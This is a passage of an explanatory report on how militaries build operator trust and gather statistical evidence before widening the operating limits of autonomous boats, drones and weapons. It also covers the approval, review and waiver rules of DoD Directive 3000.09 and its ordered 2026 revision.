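The cadets' military education may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and were much better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct compared with 52% for the civilians. Statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of such a large gap.

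The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates disuse by including many people whose first answer already agreed with the algorithm and who therefore had no reason to change it. The advice was correct only about half the time, so participants would otherwise have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

Neither experiment tested long-term supervision. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a console operator often sees the machine's classification first. They received no feedback after practice, so they could not learn when the adviser was likely to be wrong. They were also prompted with a question every round, so the experiments could not measure failures to notice a problem when no alarm has sounded. Such failures may be the greater danger with a quiet autonomous boat.

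### Pilots and uncrewed aircraft

Flight studies can show how trust changes over months, though they involve fewer people. Wang (2025) and six co-authors reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They describe shifts in people's trust, and in the point at which they were willing to rely on the automation, during normal autonomous flight. This is useful evidence that a single trust score soon goes out of date. But normal flights provide less evidence of how people respond to a serious fault, and a fighter pilot who directs a drone from another cockpit faces a different problem.

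Lt. Col. Jensen told a conference in February 2026 that his staff at the Experimental Operations Unit treat CCA software much like a student pilot (AFA transcript, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). They want to see it stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before they give it harder work. This is a sensible way to build trust in specific skills, provided that nobody takes good flying as evidence of good tactical judgement. A student pilot can fall back on common sense when something strange happens, but the software may not be able to.

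Jensen also said that managing other aircraft while flying one's own is very mentally demanding, although he expects better autonomy to reduce the burden. A busy pilot may accept a drone's proposal simply to get on with flying. Other crews also have to judge whether they can rely on the drone. Jensen pointed out that in a formation of 150 aircraft, everyone nearby must be able to count on it to stay in its own block of airspace.

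Frequent software changes make this harder. After a pilot has learned that a program turns too late, an update may fix that fault and introduce another. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told the same panel that the Air Force was still working out how to help aircrew adapt to such changes. Until it finds a way, pilots should probably treat the drone as a partly new aircraft after any update that affects its decisions.

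### Trust readiness levels

Some American space organisations have proposed a formal scale for this kind of learning. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, wrote it for a partnership between the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. One scale measures the technical maturity of an autonomous system, and a separate one measures how far people have come to trust it. The trust scale runs as follows:

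| Level | Who must find the system acceptable or understandable |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its designer must find the expected performance acceptable |
| 2 | Its designer must understand how it performs the task |
| 3 | A tester must find it acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | A tester, in several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | An operator, in simulation |
| 6 | An operator, in a relevant environment |
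| 7 | An operator, in the real operating environment |
| 8 | An operator, in several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators, in the same range of conditions |

Designers and testers cannot take a system past level 5 by themselves, because the higher levels require operators to evaluate it directly. Level 8 is especially useful to an armed force that wants to widen a limit, but an operator who has seen only successful flights cannot reach level 8. The published CCA trials probably fit around level 6, since operators have flown the drones over military ranges but the Air Force has not reported deliberately provoking errors.

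An obvious weakness of the scale is that people can accept a system they should not. Air defence crews who admired Patriot's automatic mode before 2003 could have met the acceptance part of level 9 fairly easily. Hobbs and colleagues guard against this by reading the two scales together, so that high trust in an immature system counts as overconfidence. They do not specify how many operators must take part or how to measure their understanding, and they say the criteria need more research.

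### What better operators can justify

Operator learning can support a limit on how many boats one person supervises. Suppose the patrol boat meets 100 vessels in a four-hour watch, and one operator can check 100 identifications in that time. In fog the operator should check them all, which leaves no time for a second boat. In clear weather, an operator who knows the software's strengths might check one in five and supervise five boats.

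That would leave about 20 unnoticed mistakes per watch, four from each boat. A navy that is counting merchant ships might well accept them, but it should not accept them from boats that can open fire. The navy would also have to decide what to do if fog arrives while all five boats are at sea, because the operator would then have 500 identifications to check and time for only 100. It might allow five boats in clear weather on condition that four stop or return to port when visibility falls.

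Experience can also justify requiring approval less often. A crew might begin by approving every course change and later step in only when it objects. But if the crew has approved a thousand changes and refused none, the software may be excellent or the crew may have stopped checking. The navy would need to know which before it relaxed the rule.

Operator skill can't raise the boat's 55% accuracy in fog. A good crew can catch the boat's mistakes if it has time and a separate source of information, such as a crewed ship's radar. With only the same murky camera picture the software used, the crew may do no better. Before the boat can work unsupervised in fog, engineers have to improve the sensor or the software, and testers have to show that the improvement works.

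### Complacency after a clean record

Narrow limits are supposed to make serious failures rare, so many operators may not see one before the limits are widened. Suppose 40 operators each supervise a boat for 50 hours, and a boat makes a serious mistake once every 200 hours on average. The boats will make about 10 serious mistakes in those 2,000 hours, so at least 30 of the 40 operators will probably never have seen one. The navy then widens the limits to include fog, where a boat makes a serious mistake every 20 hours on average. Each operator can now expect two or three in the next 50 hours, after a long period in which paying attention seemed to achieve nothing.

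A runtime assurance monitor can make the record look even cleaner by stopping the boat before each near miss. If it does so without alerting the crew, they may conclude that the main software is safer than it is. The navy could partly prevent this by showing crews each time the monitor intervened.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the danger is real. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial in which 29 drivers used a system that helps keep a car in its lane. In the last two weeks, drivers had higher odds of being distracted or taking both hands off the wheel when they used the system than when they drove manually.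 The three groups were small, and the pattern differed between them. The trial did not involve soldiers or a widening of operating limits, but the difference appeared within four weeks.

Some relaxation in checking is reasonable, because an operator who checks a reliable boat as closely as an unreliable one wastes effort that could go elsewhere. The patrol-boat crew did badly partly for that reason. But operators have fitted their checking habits to the old conditions, and they may keep those habits after the limits change.

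### Training for the next stage

The simplest remedy is to let operators see the system fail before its failures can do harm. The scale Hobbs and colleagues proposed requires this at level 8, and the finding about variable accuracy supports it indirectly. Before allowing the patrol boat into fog, the navy could put each crew in a simulator, insert unannounced some of the wrong identifications the software made during fog trials, and record how many the crew caught. This would also help explain a record with no refusals, because a crew that approves the planted mistakes is probably not checking the identifications.

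The mistakes must be realistic and fairly unpredictable. If every drill contains exactly one error, crews will relax once they find it. Too many errors could make crews use the system too little, especially if they have little experience of the real boat. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single mistake by an automated system would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

Crews can also make their own judgement before they see the software's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best design remedies for automation bias encourage people to think critically and check the machine's output independently. Explaining how the software reached its answer is a less certain remedy, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Independent checks take time, so they suit a patrol boat watching merchant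 ships much better than a battery facing ballistic missiles.

Another method is to let the software propose actions without carrying them out. NASA's engineers did this with a program that chooses targets for a Mars rover's instruments, and let it carry out more of the steps as their confidence grew. A boat's crew could compare the software's proposed course with their own for several weeks, including in fog, while a person steered. Disagreements would be much more common than accidents, and each would teach the crew something about the software. The crew would learn less about how quickly they could take over while the software was steering, and would still need to practise that at sea.

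## How much evidence is needed to widen a limit

Once crews can catch a patrol boat's mistakes, the navy must still decide how many successful trips justify letting the boat do something new. Statistics can give a fairly clear answer if the boat, its job and its conditions stay the same. But for rare and serious failures, the number is often more trips than any navy can make, and widening a limit usually changes the conditions, the software or both.

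### Clearing one task at a time

Task-based certification is the Department of Defense guidebook's method of adding tasks one at a time. Testers assess whether a system can do the tasks its mission requires, instead of passing or failing it on each separate requirement. They divide the mission into tasks. For a patrol boat, these might include following a route, avoiding other vessels, identifying them, and returning home when it loses its radio link. For each task, testers choose measures such as accuracy, time taken and safety. They then run realistic live or simulated scenarios that include threats and unexpected events, and adjust the boat or the scenarios in response to what they learn.

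If the boat can follow a route and avoid traffic but often misidentifies ships, the navy can clear it for limited operations, such as carrying supplies along a fixed route, and withhold clearance for patrols until its identification improves. People qualify similarly, and the guidebook suggests borrowing the standards that the force already sets for human operators, but warns that these may not exist or may not suit a machine. A navigation exam for sailors can leave out much that any sailor knows, so a boat might pass it without that knowledge.

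The guidebook lists several drawbacks. Realistic scenarios and good measures take a long time to develop, and the tests may need simulators, ranges and specialists. Some judgements, especially about complex decisions, are subjective. For example, two experienced captains could easily disagree about whether a boat gave way early enough. The method also assumes that the system will keep improving, but some programmes do not need it to.

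Tasks can also interfere with each other. A boat might be good at avoiding ships and at identifying them, but fail when it has to do both at once because it turns its camera away from the traffic. The navy therefore has to test the combinations of tasks it intends to allow. It also has to decide how many successes are enough for a certificate, and the guidebook's account of the method gives no number.

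### The rule of three

Suppose a boat has the same probability *p* of failing on every trip, and one trip's result does not affect another's. The chance of *n* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

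Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if a system completes a number of sorties without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about three divided by that number. After 300 clean sorties, a force can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1%. The true figure may be much lower, but 300 sorties are too few to show that. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the force needs about 30,000 clean sorties, which would take ten boats more than eight years at one trip per boat per day.

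If one failure occurs in *n* trips, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the force would need roughly 470 trips, instead of the 300 needed with no failures, to claim the same 1% bound.

Road vehicles need even more evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give the American death rate as about one per 100 million miles driven in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. They cite a published figure of 275 million miles, calculated from a slightly more exact death rate.

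The rule also depends on the trips being independent. Ten boats with identical software crossing the same bay on the same calm night provide much less evidence than ten unrelated trips would, because if the calm weather happens to keep a fault from appearing in one boat, it will probably do the same for the others. An overall bound can also hide a weak spot. If only 30 of the 300 sorties took place in fog, the bound for fog is about 10%. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, though each estimate then has less data behind it.

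Testers can run fewer trials if they assume more. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes certifying a driving skill on the assumption that a car that passes one test will very probably pass similar ones. This is reasonable for distances and speeds, since a boat that avoids a ship 200 metres away will probably avoid one 210 metres away. The assumption is much less safe for anything that depends on what a camera recognises, because a small change in glare may matter more than a large change in distance.

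### Reliability growth

Engineers do not usually leave a new system alone for 300 trips. They find faults and fix them, and they want to know how fast the system is improving. A common model, which the US Army has long used for ordinary equipment, counts the total failures *N* after *t* hours of testing:

*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. Failures arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, become less frequent if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβ*t*^(β − 1).

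If λ = 2 and β = 0.5, the boat will have failed 20 times by hour 100 and 40 times by hour 400, and its failure rate will have fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 an hour between those points. Each time engineers want to halve the rate, they need four times as many total hours. If the navy wants one failure in 100 hours, it should expect to reach that rate at hour 10,000, after 200 failures. A planner who had promised it by hour 1,000 would know early on that this was unrealistic.

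The Department of Defense guidebook recommends plotting several such curves for an autonomous system, including ones for major failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions. It warns that analysts can pick an unsuitable model, that simple models may not fit complex systems, and that most models do not account for changes in the environment. If the boat moves from open sea to a busy port at hour 400, the curve is not good evidence that it will have 0.05 failures an hour there. The curve can also overstate the boat's reliability if crews start avoiding conditions in which it has failed.

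Autonomy weakens the model in two other ways. The count includes only failures that somebody notices, and a wrong decision can go unnoticed if no accident follows. The model also assumes that repairs mostly help. Replacing a cracked pipe leaves the rest of an engine as it was, but retraining a vision program to recognise rowing boats may make it worse at recognising buoys. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement.

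Analysts can also easily get a false result by applying the growth model and the rule of three to the same sorties. The growth model assumes that engineers keep changing the boat, while the rule of three assumes that nobody changes it. If 300 clean sorties cover five versions of the software with 60 sorties each, the bound for the last version is 5%, not 1%.

### Letting safe operation justify a little more

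These calculations seem to leave a force unable to justify widening a limit. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe this problem for self-driving cars. Only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about how safe a car is, but that uncertainty is a good reason not to permit large-scale use. They suggest basing the decision to deploy on testing, careful engineering, feedback after deployment and safety culture.

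Bishop and colleagues offer a way to calculate how fast a gradual approach can go. Their method uses what engineers believed beforehand and the safe operation since then to work out how much longer the system can run before the chance of a mishap becomes too high. They call this amount of operation the *confidence horizon*. Calculating it is a more modest goal than determining whether the failure rate is low enough for the system's whole life.

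Suppose a boat has made 1,000 trips without a collision, and the navy wants 95% confidence that it can make another 1,000. Before the first trip, engineers thought it 82% likely that the boat had no design fault that could cause a collision in these conditions. Nobody knows how bad the fault would be in the other 18% of cases, so the method assumes whatever is worst for the prediction. A fault that caused a collision every 50 trips would almost certainly have appeared by now, and a fault that caused one every million trips would hardly matter over the next 1,000. The worst case is in between, at roughly one collision in 1,340 trips. A boat with that fault has about a 47.5% chance of completing 1,000 clean trips and a 22.6% chance of completing 2,000. Therefore:

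- Chance of 1,000 clean trips: 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475 = 0.906
- Chance of 2,000 clean trips: 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.226 = 0.861
- Chance of the second 1,000, given the first: 0.861/0.906 = 0.95

The navy can therefore go ahead, if it accepts a 5% risk and trusts the original 82%. The prior confidence it needs depends on how far it wants to go:

| Further operation, as a multiple of clean operation so far | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence of no mishap |
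|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row, the clean record adds almost nothing, so the navy is relying on what its engineers believed at the start. In the first row, even engineers who think a fault is as likely as not can justify 200 more trips after 1,000 clean ones, and 240 more if those go well. But the risk accumulates, and over five such steps the worst-case chance of at least one mishap is more than one in five.

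The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, which supports a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. That would last those five vehicles ten years. If the owner then adds ten vehicles every month, the same horizon lasts only about ten months. If the owner instead adds three a month for the first year, it lasts about 15 months. This is a good reason to limit the number of copies in early service, even when each copy has behaved perfectly.

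The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the trips. Bishop and colleagues mention careful development, laboratory tests of the machine-learning parts, simulation, driving on closed tracks, and the record of similar systems. They doubt that anyone could credibly claim a complex learned program has no dangerous faults. That claim is easier to support for a simple safety monitor of the kind used in runtime assurance, at least where the surroundings are simple too. They think the argument could cover the whole working life of a heavy truck in a mine, but only the early period of a car for public roads. A patrol boat is more like the truck when it operates on an empty range and more like the car when it operates in a crowded strait.

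Engineers can also be wrong about their own work. The first Ariane 5 rocket was launched with a fault in its control system that was certain to destroy it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as later examples of badly wrong safety assessments. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed how much a modest doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission, but thinks that if this is wrong the chance could be 1 in 100. The assessor should then put the chance at 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 1,000. That is ten thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

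Operation without mishaps can reduce that doubt, but only if the system stays the same and its future work contains the same mixture of situations as its past work. In this version of the argument, a single mishap also invalidates the claim. That is a reasonable reaction for an early fleet, but it means a force cannot use the method to decide what to do next.

### Why evidence may not transfer

Adding boats to an existing route may satisfy those conditions, but sending the boats out at night does not, because they will meet situations that are absent from the daytime record.

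Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much evidence from old conditions counts in new ones. In their example, a self-driving car has operated safely through autumn and winter and now has to operate in spring and summer, when it should meet fewer dangerous situations. The assessor is 90% sure that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations. Under cautious assumptions, 1,000 situations without a failure in the old season replace only about 120 in the new one. After a while, more driving in the old season hardly helps, because it cannot remove the assessor's 10% doubt about whether the new season is more dangerous.

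That example is favourable because the car moves from harder conditions to easier ones. A force that widens a limit usually moves to harder ones, and cannot claim that fog or darkness is no worse than clear daylight. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reached a similar result for a new city or a new software version. Even after 69 million clean miles, and with 80% confidence that the new case was safer, a cautious assessor with a very demanding target could need another 69 million.

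These results are pessimistic by design, and an engineer who knows how a boat works can often improve on them by working out which parts of its record still apply. A thousand hours of daytime running are good evidence about the engine at night, fairly good evidence about the steering, and poor evidence about the camera. The navy can then use most of its night trials to test the camera.

An enemy can also make a rare failure common by causing it deliberately. Suppose the boat's software ignores any vessel painted in a certain pattern, and one vessel in 10,000 has that pattern. The boat could easily build up an excellent record. But if an enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every attacking boat, the failure rate in those encounters rises from 0.01% to 100%. No number of ordinary trips protects against this, because the enemy does not choose situations at random. The navy needs testers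 who try to defeat the boat, and it should treat their failure to do so as useful but limited evidence, since the enemy will have more time.

A software update can invalidate the evidence even if the boat stays in the same waters. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing to keep pace with changes in an AI model and to continue after a system enters service. It also requires a set of test data that the developers never see, which must include conditions missing from the training data and is supposed to grow over time. This set lets testers check an update within days and makes it harder for developers to tune the software to the test. It cannot replace trials at sea, because recorded images do not react to what the boat does. The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, or to generative AI.

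How much evidence a force must gather again after a software update depends on what the update changes. A new map display may affect only operator training. Retraining the vision program should reset the count of clean identifications to zero, but the engine's record remains valid. If engineers have not kept the parts of the software separate, they may be unable to tell which case an update resembles, and should then assume the worse one.

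### Declaring an envelope in war

All of this assumes that the force can describe the conditions it is clearing the system for. Car makers can do this reasonably well by listing weather, road types and speeds, and testers can sample from the list and report how much they have covered. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that this method is much harder to use in war, where conditions are contested and hard to state in advance.

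They discuss AI that helps a headquarters plan and coordinate operations, working through many steps and choosing its own tools and sources of information. The same difficulty applies to a patrol boat. A navy can clear the boat to operate when visibility is above two kilometres and waves are below one metre, and the crew can check both conditions. The navy could also require that no enemy be disguised as a fishing boat, but neither the crew nor the patrol boat could detect when that condition stopped being true.

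Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the evidence can support only fairly narrow claims about such systems. For the boat, a narrow claim would be that it can follow a merchant ship at 500 metres in daylight while satellite navigation works, rather than that it is safe in the strait. The narrow claim is less useful to a commander, but testers can check it, and the crew will usually know when it no longer holds.

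They also describe how evidence can go out of date when nobody has changed the software. In one of their scenarios, a system keeps a picture of the battlefield and passes it from one shift of officers to the next, mixing its own guesses with real observations. Those guesses then affect what the system does, but its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. A boat that starts every patrol with the same stored data avoids this problem, but one that remembers which vessels it has judged harmless may not. To check for this, the navy could keep an untouched copy of the certified software, give it some of the same sensor data, and compare its decisions with those of the boat at sea.

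Nobody yet has a good answer to how large a difference should trigger a new test, and Richard and colleagues leave that question open. They drew their conclusions from published methods and the known properties of these systems, not from operational trials, and many of the remedies they discuss have not been validated in military use. However, a force can follow one of their suggestions without new technology, by giving its evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for renewing it.

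### A worked decision

Suppose a navy has four unarmed patrol boats that are allowed to operate only in daylight, and it wants them to patrol a fishing ground at night. The navy counts a failure whenever a boat passes within 50 metres of another vessel. In night trials the boats have had 600 encounters without a failure. About one in ten of the vessels they encountered carried no lights, which matches a survey of the fishing ground.

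By the rule of three, the failure probability is below 0.5% per encounter. Engineers' simulations suggest that one failure in 20 would end in a collision and one collision in ten would injure somebody, so one failure in 200 would cause an injury. Each boat would have about 150 encounters a month. Before seeing any results, the navy decided to accept no more than 0.01 expected injuries a month, which is roughly a 1% chance of one injury.

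Multiplying the upper bound on failure by the number of encounters and by 1/200 gives a cautious estimate for each plan:

| Plan for one month | Clean encounters so far | Upper bound on failure | Encounters planned | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four boats immediately | 600 | 0.50% | 600 | 0.015 |
| One boat | 600 | 0.50% | 150 | 0.004 |
| Then two boats | 750 | 0.40% | 300 | 0.006 |
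| Then four boats | 1,050 | 0.29% | 600 | 0.009 |

The navy should not send all four boats at once. If nothing goes wrong, it can reach the same point in the third month without exceeding its limit in any month.

The severity estimate is the least reliable number here. If one failure in five led to a collision, every figure in the last column would be four times higher, and even a single boat, at 0.015, would exceed the limit. A clean record cannot correct an error in this estimate, because it contains no failures to show how often they lead to collisions. The navy could protect itself by lowering the boats' speed limit at night when it widens another limit.

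The navy also has to decide in advance how many failures would return the boats to daylight-only operation. One option is to return them after a single failure. Suppose the boats fail once in 1,000 encounters, a rate the navy would readily accept. Four boats at sea would still have a 45% chance of at least one failure in a month, so this rule would often restrict good boats. If they fail once in 200 encounters, which is too often, the rule would catch the problem in that month 95% of the time. Waiting for a second failure would reduce false alarms to 12%, but would catch the bad boats only 80% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to drop back to one boat after the first failure and to daylight-only operation after the second.

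Some conditions for tightening a limit should not require a failure. The night clearance could lapse if far more than one vessel in ten turns out to be unlit, if engineers change the detection software, if the boats stop recording their encounters properly, or if three months pass without a review. A rise in emergency stops would also be a useful warning, although the navy would not know at first how closely they relate to collisions.

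Suppose the first failure happens on the 700th encounter, while one boat is on patrol. If the engineers leave the software alone, the upper bound becomes about 0.7%, and the expected number of injuries in a month with one boat is still only 0.005. If they correct the fault, the boat is probably safer, but the 700 encounters were with the old version. They can replay the recordings through the new software to look for new mistakes, but the recordings cannot show how a fishing crew would have reacted to a different course. If the fault is serious and the repair is simple, the navy should make the repair, even though by the numbers alone it would do better to keep sailing with the fault. It should then repeat enough of the night trials to check the repair, and start again with one boat.

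## Who may widen a limit, and under which rules

The calculations in the night-patrol example gave the navy a cautious estimate of how many people its boats would injure. Someone still had to decide that 0.01 injuries a month was acceptable, and someone had to sign the order allowing the boats to go out. Armed forces usually split these decisions among several people, partly so that the officer who most wants to field a system cannot also certify that it is safe.

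### Who decides what

Suppose the navy puts a gun on one of the boats. Before the boat fires at anything, these people have a say:

| Who | What they do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Test authority | Reports how the boat performed, and in which conditions | Permit or forbid its use |
| Safety authority | Certifies that the boat and gun are safe to operate in stated conditions | Decide whether the navy needs them |
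| Senior officials | Approve fielding for certain missions, targets and places | Run the operation |
| Commander | Sets limits for one operation | Go beyond what the others have cleared |

In the United States, the Defense Department's operational test office (DOT&E) judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing, but a bad report does not by itself keep a weapon out of service. In 2012, the office advised the Air Force to delay evaluating F-35A training, but the Air Force went ahead.

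Dividing the work also makes it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem. The Army did not act on its testers' warnings about Patriot.

Tightening a limit should be much quicker than widening one. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires clear procedures for switching functions off, so an operator who sees a boat behaving strangely can stop it without a senior officer's approval. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request further instructions from the operator.

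Who may lift a restriction depends on who imposed it. A commander who keeps autonomous boats in port for a week because of a local festival can send them out again afterwards, since others have already cleared them for the conditions they are returning to. If the safety authority withdrew the boats' night certificate after a collision, the commander has to wait for it to issue a new one before sending them out at night.

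### Which weapons need senior approval

The Pentagon issued the directive, numbered 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted an official as saying it did not prohibit any particular weapon. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer, take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

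Before development, reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that crews have shown they can use the weapon properly and that testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures. They also check that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone is ready to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. The directive does not say how many successful trials are enough, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

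These weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or very heavy attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same conditions on supervision and targets
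- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

The exemption for defending bases and ships probably covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do in automatic mode. But "equipment" includes aircraft with people inside, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, but the three officials do not have to look at the results.

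If Israel's Gaza border guns were American and fired autonomously, they would need senior approval because neither defensive exemption covers weapons that target people. The unarmed patrol boats would not need it because the directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles. The navy would use its own safety and testing rules to decide whether the boats could operate at night.

The CCA appears to be exempt from senior approval as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the Air Force wanted the drone to choose its own targets, it would need that approval to develop the mode and again to field it, so a squadron commander could not make the change alone.

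### Limits that exist only in policy

Some weapons can already do more than their users allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and attack a target without help. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. If so, changing the software settings or standing orders might be enough to make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous.

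Combatant commanders run American operations in a particular region or for a particular purpose. The directive bars them from using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions unless senior officials have specifically approved it.

A broad interpretation of what counts as a specific group of targets can also loosen the limits on a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not say whether the swarm may search for and attack them individually. A commander who interprets it as allowing this could give the swarm much of the freedom of an autonomous weapon without asking anyone in Washington.

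### When a changed weapon returns for review

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if a change takes it substantially outside what the officials approved. The change may be to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use. An armed boat cleared to fire at explosive drone boats in open water would probably need new reviews before the navy used it in a busy port or against crewed boats. It might also need them if the enemy learned to disguise drone boats as fishing boats, even if its own software had not changed.

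The directive does not define "substantially", so a lot depends on how the officials worded their first approval. The navy could hardly claim that approval for "daylight use more than 20 kilometres from shore" covered a night patrol in a port, but it could claim this fairly easily if the approval were for "maritime defence". Narrow wording gives the officials more control, but it could send dozens of small changes back to three busy officials. They could avoid some of these referrals by approving a series of stages at the start, naming the evidence needed for each, and letting the navy decide when the boat had produced it.

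Once a weapon has finished its initial operational testing, testers must check that each software change, however small, has not weakened the weapon's critical safety features. A new operating state, such as a mode in which a boat keeps following a target after losing its radio link, needs its own tests. If engineers change how the boat moves from one state to another, for example from following to firing, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) may require a new test of the whole system.

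### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but the directive's separate requirements for testing, training and legal review still apply. The directive does not limit how long a waiver may last.

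Congress added a reporting duty in the defence authorisation act for 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text. The secretary of defense must notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days of issuing it, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

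This check is fairly weak because the notice can arrive after the military has used the weapon, and the committees cannot veto the waiver. The rule also covers only waivers, so it does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it decides that a weapon is exempt or that a change is not substantial. The same section of the act requires the Pentagon to include legal reviews in its separate reports to Congress on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

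### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. The stated reason for the annual reviews was the rapid change in AI capabilities. The memorandum was also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in a January speech that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as people intend. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, quotes the speech.

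A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or local civilians (Gallego, 2026). An allied government might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy that understood this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger, whether it had briefed allies, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

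Gallego's point about allies is a good one, because getting a weapon to units six months sooner is of little use if the host country refuses to let it take off. But he was writing before anyone outside the Pentagon could have seen a new draft, so he was objecting to the deadline and the memorandum's aims. A quick rewrite could even make the rules clearer, for example by explaining what happens when a target group scatters.

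The revised directive was due on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon finished the revision or which approvals it changed.

Other documents suggest that the Pentagon wants more room for autonomy and faster approvals. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV, reports that an unpublished April revision of American targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That wording comes from a chapter about the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

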